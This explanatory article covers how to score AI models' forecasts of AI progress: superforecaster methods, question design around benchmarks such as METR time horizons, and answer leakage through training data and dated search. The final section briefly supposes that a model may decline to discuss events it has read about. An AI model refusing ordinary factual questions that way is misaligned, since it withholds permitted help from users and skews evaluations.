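# Scoring AI models' forecasts of AI progress with the methods used to rate superforecasters

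## How superforecasters came to be rated, and what is asked of AI models

Superforecasters are people with a top accuracy record in a forecasting tournament, a contest in which participants put probabilities on future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, of the University of Pennsylvania, gave the name to the best 2% of their volunteers in a series of tournaments that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015. The method can also score forecasts made by machines. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) already described such contests as a way to find out which individuals, teams or algorithms forecast better, and on which topics. Large language models can now enter them, and some of the questions are about AI itself, such as what score a system will reach on a test, when a company will release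 a product, or how many people will use it. A model's score is easy to compute but harder to interpret, so it helps to see first how the volunteers' scores became meaningful.

### Why one forecast is not enough

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, of an event whose outcome other people can check. One tournament question asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. A forecaster might answer 80%, and could change the number at any time until the question closed. Resolving a question means settling it as yes, no or a number, by a rule that its author fixed in advance. A question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China set the threshold at 20 infections and five casualties, so that nobody could later dispute what "significant" meant.

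Assad's fall would not by itself have shown that the 80% was a mistake, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. A single outcome can even give better forecasters a worse score than weaker ones. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a question from September 2011 that asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and went lower as the weeks passed without a deadly clash. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. The tournament used Brier scores, a squared-error measure on which lower is better. Its version runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.5 to a constant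 50%; most work on language models uses a version that gives scores half as large. On this question, forecasters with training who worked in teams averaged 1.44, while untrained people working alone averaged 1.31. Over the whole tournament, the trained teams were clearly more accurate.

Luck of this kind matters less as the number of questions grows. Suppose each event has a true 70% chance, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 50%. On a single question, the better forecaster gets the worse score 30% of the time. Over 25 unrelated questions, she scores worse only if fewer than 15 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 10%. Over 100 questions, the probability is about 1%. Good forecasters differ from each other by much less than these two do, so telling them apart takes more questions, often hundreds. The calculation also assumes that the questions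 are unrelated, which is doubtful for questions about AI.

### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded the *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* (ACE) programme to make intelligence forecasts more accurate and test them against real events. Five university-based groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and Mellers, won every year. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts for the project on more than 500 events over four years. IARPA (2017) later made the data public.

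IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their methods. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers. Of these, 1,593 stated probabilities directly and the rest traded in prediction markets. The project randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and to work alone or in groups. At the end of the year, it placed the 60 top performers, five from each of twelve experimental conditions, in five elite teams of twelve.

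If the first-year leaders had mostly been lucky, their second-year scores should have fallen back towards the average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of it. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters' scores averaged 0.25 in the first week, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with training. In the last week, the averages were 0.07 and 0.16.

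### How well the skill lasted

That result is impressive, but it reflects both who was selected for the elite teams and how being on those teams changed the way they worked. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of regular teams made 1.6. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015), the project's main paper on whether accuracy persists, reports that high accuracy held two years in a row and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

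Cleaner evidence that some people are consistently better forecasters comes from the volunteers who never joined an elite team. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. People chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question to keep anyone from looking skilled by choosing easy ones. Cronbach's alpha, which here measures how consistently the same people did well across questions, was 0.88. It would be near zero if scores were pure luck. The researchers also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the 199 questions. Some of that gap may also reflect working conditions,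 since some of these people had teammates and others worked alone.

Published figures for how well forecasters' performance persists from year to year vary a good deal. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year and that the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports lower correlations from the same project. Leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. When researchers split each person's questions into two random halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.75.

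A higher correlation between random halves makes sense, because they share the same months, teammates and level of effort. It is less clear why the book's 0.65 is so much higher than the leaderboard correlations. Even the lowest correlation is well above zero, and this persistence is the reason a score can be treated as a rating of skill. But a correlation of 0.4 implies that someone who finished one standard deviation above average should expect to be only about 0.4 standard deviations above it next season, so one season's leaderboard is a noisy guide to skill. For organisers with the resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of forecasters and asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months before selecting the top 2%.

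### Two questions about AI progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that surveys 339 AI experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's questions are good examples of what forecasters are now asked about AI.

One of its questions is what score AI systems will reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for testing AI systems). Its mathematics problems might occupy a doctoral student for several days. On the panel, the median expert answered 75% and the median member of the public 50%.

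Another question, about deployment, is what share of US ride-hailing trips will take place in cars that need no human driver (formally, "SAE Level 4 or above") in 2027 and in 2030. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains his answers of 2.2% and 17.3%, which match a yearly doubling from 0.27%. He expected city-by-city regulation to hold the cars back. The median expert gave 7.3% for 2027. Such answers convert easily into probabilities. The median expert would give more than a 50% chance that the share will exceed 5% in 2027, and Mayland would give less, so one of them will score better when the outcome is known.

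Mayland also forecast whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. He gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2027, mainly because of the question's resolution rule. The Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication, so a solution would have had to be published before the end of 2025 to count. The institute has recognised only one of the problems as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, and announced this seven years after the solution was published. A human or AI forecaster who had not read the rule could easily give too high a probability, however much they knew about AI.

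### Four conditions behind the rating, and how models strain them

The volunteers forecast events that had not happened yet, so nobody knew the answers. A language model may already have seen the answer in its training data if the event happened before its training cutoff, the date after which that data is said to hold little or nothing. For example, a model with a mid-2025 cutoff that is asked about driverless trips at the end of 2024 may recall the figure instead of forecasting it. Testers can use only questions that resolve after the cutoff, but cutoffs are blurry, and a model with a search tool may be able to look up the answer.

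The volunteers also faced many questions, 199 in the first two years. A model can answer thousands in a day, but few AI-progress questions resolve in the months after a given model's cutoff, and the ride-hailing question above won't have its first answer until 2027. The outcomes are also correlated. A single strong new system can raise the top score on FrontierMath and a dozen other mathematics benchmarks in the same week. A forecaster who didn't anticipate that release would be wrong on all thirteen for the same reason, so the thirteen questions may provide little more evidence than one.

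Everyone in the tournament drew on the same list of 199 questions but answered only 121 on average, so the researchers had to adjust for differences in difficulty. A tester can avoid this problem by making a model answer every question. Timing is a worse problem. In the project's second year, even untrained people working alone improved their scores from 0.46 in a question's first week to 0.26 in its last, simply because more had happened by then. If people forecast in January and a model forecasts the same question in March, the model has an easier task, and a better score shows very little about skill.

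Finally, each volunteer's record described the same person throughout. Someone who began in September 2011 was still recognisably the same forecaster in April 2013, with more practice. Developers replace their models faster than that, sometimes within months, so a model may be out of use before two seasons of questions have resolved. The forecast also depends on the scaffold, the software that searches for news, prompts the model repeatedly and combines its answers. If the search tool or the prompt changes, the old record belongs to a slightly different forecaster. The Good Judgment Project had a mild form of this problem when it moved its best people into elite teams. Models do have one advantage over people, because a tester can run the same model again on new questions without practice effects or loss of interest, as long as the developer keeps that exact version available.

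### Calibrated, accurate, trustworthy on AI

People who report a model's results often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% occur. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. Kokotajlo compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters. One is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.32 on the project's scale, about the middle of the pack. The other is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.13, close to the very best. They differ in discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that will not. Mellers and colleagues attributed much of the superforecasters' lead to discrimination.

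A model is accurate if its forecasts are close to the outcomes, which requires both calibration and discrimination. Any claim of accuracy applies only to a particular list of questions. In the tournament's first two years, spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53, and the average participant in the 743-person study scored 0.30, but 0.30 would be a poor score on a list of near-certainties.

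Even if a model has forecast elections and oil prices well, its forecasts of AI progress might not deserve the same trust. There is some evidence that forecasting skill is general. In Mellers and colleagues' data, people who did well on one region, question format or time span tended to do well on the others. However, all of those questions were about politics and economics, and the longest stayed open for 418 days. Kokotajlo, writing for a group that studies the future of AI, thought the habits of good forecasters looked like general truth-finding skills, but he accepted that the tournament gave no direct evidence on whether anyone can predict advanced AI.

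## Writing questions about AI progress that can be scored

Many published predictions about AI can't be scored. The State of AI Report reviews the field and makes predictions each year, and later grades them as hit, partial or miss. For 2025 it predicted that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in the chipmaker's market position, and it graded this a hit. The grade seems fair, but the prediction didn't specify how large a dent would have counted. The predictions also don't include probabilities, so a correct prediction that looked nearly certain gets the same grade as one that looked unlikely.

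### From a claim to a question

The claim "AI will do most coding by 2027" is hard to score because two people could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it came true. "Most" could refer to lines of code, finished projects or hours of work. "Coding" may or may not include deciding what to build and checking the result. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

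A scorable version has to fix a quantity, a date and a source. One possibility uses GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where each change carries a record of its authors:

> Will more than half of the changes that enter the 100 most-starred Python projects on GitHub between 1 October and 31 December 2027 name an AI tool as author or co-author? The projects are those GitHub lists on 1 January 2027. A script published with the question counts the changes on 31 January 2028. It excludes projects that their owners have deleted or hidden by then.

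This question is much narrower than the claim. A programmer can let an AI tool write a change without crediting it, so the count partly depends on how often programmers disclose AI use. Popular public projects may also differ from the private code that companies write. Someone who cares about hours of work would need a different question, and its answer could be very different.

The choice of what to forecast can matter more than anything else in the question. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The answer to which model is best also depends on the measure. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports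 scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### Yes or no, a number, or a date

The GitHub question has a yes/no answer, which makes it simple to score but loses information, since shares of 5% and 49% both count as "no". The question writer could instead ask for the share itself, with quantiles to show the forecaster's uncertainty. A quantile is the value below which the forecaster puts a given probability. For example, a forecaster with a median of 30% and a 90th percentile of 60% thinks the share has a 50% chance of exceeding 30% and a 10% chance of exceeding 60%. Numerical forecasts need their own scoring rules, which are described later.

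A question can also divide the possible answers into bins, as *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* does on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. At one point, bettors put 18%, 18% and 17% on the three shortest doubling times, which implies a 53% chance of less than four months. Under the market's rules, a clear successor of comparable difficulty takes over if METR replaces its tests.

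Date questions, such as when the GitHub share will first pass half, suit milestones that people expect but cannot date. The milestone might never come, so forecasters need a way to put probability on "not before the closing date". The question also has to specify which day counts, because the day a system reaches a level can differ from the day someone publishes the measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns of a potentially significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it.

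### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions in a survey run by AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Most respondents came through AI Digest's own channels, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they do not represent forecasters in general.

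OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting scores. The forecasts in the table are medians across all respondents, and the outcomes are for the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 to 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
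| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6%, first given as 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems from real projects) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was far off. However, the 40% forecast for FrontierMath makes the group look more accurate than it was, because it pools answers from before and after the o3 announcement. Respondents who answered before the announcement had a median below 24%, a level that o3 reportedly reached within weeks, while those who answered afterwards were somewhat too high.

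The outcome used to score a forecast can depend on the day someone looks it up, as it did for the OSWorld benchmark. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and changed it to 72.6% after publication, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Computer science students average 72.4% on these tasks, so the revision would also have changed the answer to a yes/no question about whether AI would beat the students in 2025 from no to yes. The starting score and the outcome also measure performance on partly different tests, because OSWorld's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web.

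Binksmith and colleagues guarded against this in their Cybench question by specifying the 40 tasks in the original 2024 paper. For RE-Bench, they specified the original seven tasks, but the published score used to resolve that question covers only five.

Their hardest case was the question of whether OpenAI would rate any model "high" for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. The median forecast was 30%. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating scheme. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would be unable to resolve the question, yet Epoch AI's results list it as a yes, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old description. Either decision is defensible, but a forecaster who said 30% gets a poor score if the question resolves as yes and no score if it is left unresolved. The question therefore needed a rule for how to resolve it if OpenAI changed the scheme.

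### Effort, reporting and ceilings

A benchmark score depends on how hard the testers try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its 0.61 on RE-Bench by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task, with only the best one counted. The survey's rules allowed this because the run cost less than paying human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, only a model's first attempt counted, because programmers don't usually have the hidden tests that show which of several fixes is correct. Binksmith and colleagues therefore excluded o3's 71.7%, a best-of-five score, although Epoch AI's table includes it as a starting point.

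Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's testing put o3 at roughly 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's highest figure was 18.7%. The survey's starting score came from OpenAI and its final score from Epoch AI, so a forecaster who carefully projected progress from OpenAI's figure would have started from the wrong baseline.

"Best score" here means the best published score. The RE-Bench outcome is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. METR likewise warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and names several prominent ones it has not measured. Forecasters therefore have to predict what companies and testers will publish as well as what models can do. Many respondents expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores, which might draw attention to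 dangerous hacking abilities. This helps explain why their Cybench forecasts were too low. The survey materials probably contributed too, because they gave the best existing score as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

Progress also becomes harder to detect as scores approach their ceiling. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Near the ceiling, a large gain in ability can raise the score by only a point or two, which could also happen by chance.

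A score can fall short of forecasts without having hit the benchmark's ceiling. Many forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified to level off near 90%, but it finished at 80.9%, even though models in Epoch AI's own runs had collectively solved 87% of the problems. On RE-Bench, some forecasts were above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the tasks. Stating the ceiling prominently in the question would probably have prevented this.

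### When the measurement is noisier than the forecast

On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that she started from the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She allowed for a possible recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

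Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval starts far below Cotra's 20th percentile and ends far above her 80th, so the estimate alone could not show whether the model had already passed her forecast or was still far below it.

By March she nonetheless thought her forecast was much too low, and guessed more than 100 hours for the end of the year. She relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks, which were estimated to take people over eight hours, at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, and ten months remained for further progress.

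The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's median was above that limit, so these tasks could not have settled her question well. In November, METR's evaluators titled their latest results *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

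Statistical choices shift the figures further. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of these times are expert estimates, used because there were no valid timings. They also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

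The doubling time of METR's time horizons may be a better subject for a question than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not cover every source of error, such as the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers. A question writer could instead ask how many of the 19 longest tasks a model will solve at least once. This count needs no fitted curve, though it also has a ceiling.

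### Revenue, adoption and hours of work

Questions about deployment avoid some of these problems and are often closer to what people want to know. But the data arrive slowly, and reasonable people count them differently. Binksmith and colleagues asked about three companies that sold little besides AI, because nobody outside Google or Microsoft can cleanly separate those companies' AI revenue from their other revenue. When xAI later acquired the social network X, they had to estimate xAI's AI revenue too.

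The question asked for annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. At a fast-growing company, the December figure is much larger than the year's total revenue, so confusing the two can badly distort a forecast. Epoch AI checked 33 written explanations and found that two clearly contained this mistake, nine referred to annualised revenue and 22 were too vague to classify.

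The starting value caused more trouble. The $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year turned out to be about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of their error.

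Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 57.7% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified. But all the ranges for a question were scored against the same outcome, so the low revenue figure may reflect one surprising year more than general overconfidence.

Adoption figures depend on what counts as adoption. *The Year AI Went Industrial* cites an index by the financial company Ramp in which 44% of US companies paid for AI tools in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. Companies that pay for a tool may not use it every day, and payment data would miss employees with free accounts. A question about adoption should therefore specify the index, the month, and what happens if the publisher changes its method.

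The share of work hours that involve AI is even harder to measure, because employers rarely record it. A tester would probably have to rely on surveys that ask workers to estimate it. The answers would be comparable over time only if the wording stayed the same and the respondents were similar. The survey would also need a definition of an "AI-assisted" hour, since someone might consult a chatbot for two minutes in an hour of writing.

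### Where to put the threshold, and when to choose the questions

Yes/no questions are most useful for measuring skill when informed people disagree about the answer. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, the expected penalty for a forecaster's error is the square of the gap between her probability and the true one. The penalty is 0.0001 if she says 1% for an event with a 2% chance, but 0.04, or 400 times as large, if she says 50% for an event with a 70% chance. A question about a far-fetched milestone therefore barely helps distinguish good forecasters from mediocre ones.

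A question writer can set a good threshold by extending the existing trend. In January 2026, this would have given a threshold of just under 20 hours for the METR time horizon. A forecaster who simply extrapolated would have answered about 50%, and one with reason to expect faster or slower progress would have had to give a different answer. However, noise can decide a close result. FrontierMath finished 2025 at 40.7%, so a threshold of 40% would have resolved as yes by about two problems in 300. The question writer can ask about several thresholds or request quantiles, although the outcomes for neighbouring thresholds are closely correlated.

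The tester must also choose the questions before the outcomes are known. Someone who wrote questions about 2025 in early 2026 would naturally think of the year's surprises, such as the jump in AI revenue, and might forget what failed to happen. Forecasters would then look more cautious than they were. In the AI Digest survey, the assessment of the forecasters depends on which questions are included. They look very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath alone, far too conservative on Cybench and revenue alone, and too bullish on SWE-bench Verified and a question about public concern over technology, where the median forecast was 2% and the outcome about 0.6%. Dropping awkward questions afterwards has a similar effect, so the tester should publish the full list in advance and report every question that could not be settled.

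### Forecasts that can change their own outcome

A published forecast can influence the event it describes. For AI models that forecast AI progress, this concern is based on reasoning about incentives, not on a documented case. Suppose a company's model predicts that the company's next system will score 80% on a benchmark. The company could treat 80% as a target, spend more on the test run, or delay publication until it reaches that number. The forecast would then come true partly because someone made it. An alarming forecast could become less likely to come true if it persuaded the company to slow down.

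A target score is easier to reach on a test with few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and their topics were public. A company could raise its measured time horizon by training on similar problems, even if it didn't intend to.

The forecasting model may also help to build the systems it is asked about, in which case its own work can affect its developer's progress and so the outcome of the forecast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

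Results from independent testers reduce the risk, but developers can still limit what those testers publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions. METR (2026) drafted an earlier summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. A question that depends on a figure the developer may withhold could end up with no answer. Testers can also seal forecasts until the questions close and separately report a model's results on questions about its own developer.

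The person who resolves the questions can have a conflict of interest too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland took part in the 2025 survey, resolved its questions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his place on the leaderboard anonymous. This removed the public credit he might have gained from a favourable decision, but he still knew which decisions would favour him. It would be safer to have the questions resolved by someone who has made no forecasts.

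## Keeping the answers out of the model

Nobody can score a forecast about 2027 until the year is over, so testers often run backtests instead. They take questions whose outcomes they already know, choose an earlier date, and ask the model to forecast as if it were that date. A backtest can give a result within hours, but it measures forecasting only if the model has no information from after the chosen date. Leakage is any route by which later information reaches the model. It improves the score, and testers can't detect it from the score alone.

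*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can get the answers: it may have memorised the outcomes in training, its search results may include later news, or the existence of a question may reveal its answer.

### Outcomes memorised in training

Suppose a tester asks a model to forecast, as of 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon that METR will have measured by June. A model whose training data runs to April may have read that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, in which case it can score well by recalling that result instead of forecasting.

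A test can miss a model's knowledge of events after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and city, 15 November in San Francisco. Nobody had announced the meeting before 8 November. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October and the model may have guessed the date.

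The instructions that a company places before every conversation can also leak answers. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and mentioned "semiconductor export restrictions 2025", although the model's cutoff was November 2024. On questions about AI, even a model's own name can leak the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) dates its questions 1 July 2026 and gives as an example whether GPT-6 would come out by 30 September. One of the models it tested was GPT-6 Astra. If that model can identify itself by name, or its scaffold's instructions include the name, it has good evidence that the answer is yes.

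A model may also have read other people's forecasts. Bettors on Manifold, for example, have been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that repeats their probability will match the crowd without showing any forecasting skill of its own.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting systems search the web, and backtests usually restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a limit of 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong link to US politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. The page may well have been old, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. A search today for promising AI start-ups, limited to 2021,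 could put Anthropic first for the same reason.

More often, the pages themselves contain later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A language model graded about 73,000 pages and found at least one that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since publication, as a benchmark's leaderboard does whenever someone adds a score. Others carried a wrong date or showed an old article beside a box of recent headlines. Omissions can also give away an answer. If a list of AI releases runs to 2026 and leaves out a product, the product probably never came out.

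Pages that leak the answer can greatly improve a model's score. On 93 yes/no questions from 2025, a model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks, and 0.108 when it instead read about five pages per question that strongly leaked the answer. The scale runs from 0 to 1, lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared date-filtered searches with what a forecaster would have seen at the time. They recorded results from four commercial search services in September 2026, while 150 questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after they had resolved. Exa's date-filtered results practically stated the outcome for 92% of these 60 questions, and Serper's did so for 43%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results and 0.224 with live results from Tavily. Apart from sports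 scores, the leaking pages were mostly earnings reports and product changelogs, where a forecaster would look for news of AI revenue and releases.

A search tool can leak later information even when every document is old, if its retrieval model was trained on later text. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026) trained retrieval models on company earnings calls up to successive yearly cutoffs. When each version built on the one before, later versions found answers in old calls better than the version available at the time. However, the later versions did not help forecast stock returns, so this kind of leak probably matters less than leaks from the pages themselves.

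### Questions that give away their own answers

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that including this question in a 2025 backtest would give away the answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved to "no".

If a question about an AI milestone has resolved before its deadline, the answer is usually "yes". Suppose that in 2026 a tester collects resolved questions and finds one on whether any system will exceed 90% on FrontierMath before 2030. The question could not resolve to "no" until 2030, so the answer must be "yes". If the tester gathers many such questions, a model that always expects rapid progress will look like an excellent forecaster. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early.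 In another dataset, *PROPHET*, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

Questions written afterwards from news reports can also hint at their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on yes/no questions from this dataset. An equivalent question about AI would be whether a little-known start-up will score 81.3% on SWE-bench Verified in the second week of March.

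To fix this, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. This excludes the FrontierMath question until 2030, whatever the answer turns out to be. For regular publications such as earnings and official statistics, Wang and colleagues use a fixed rule to calculate the threshold from figures published before the forecast date, so the outcome cannot influence it.

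### Why a declared cutoff is a weak boundary

Companies publish training cutoffs to warn users when a model's answers may be out of date, but they do not promise that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while later stages use newer data, such as users' ratings of the model's answers.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, show how a later stage can move the boundary. They gave models prompts such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the tense switches indicates what the model treats as the present. For two versions of the open model OLMo 2, it was 2021 and 2022 after the first stage of pretraining, and 2023 and 2024 after a smaller second stage.

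A model's knowledge of events can also thin out long before its declared training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) selected 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They graded each model's answers from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find sudden drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its declared cutoff of January 2025 doesn't reflect the earlier drop. The score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell sharply in September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024 and the cutoff given in its own output was September 2021.

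A tester can run the same kind of probe with dated questions about AI, such as which company released a given model or who led a given leaderboard. Refusals need to be counted separately, because a model may decline to discuss events that it has read about. Testers with access to a model's word probabilities can also use the method in *Dated Data* (2024), which estimates the cutoff from the point at which the model starts to assign lower probabilities to dated text. Across 13 models, the tense test had an average error of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for this older method. An error of ten months is still too large for AI questions, since top scores can change within weeks.

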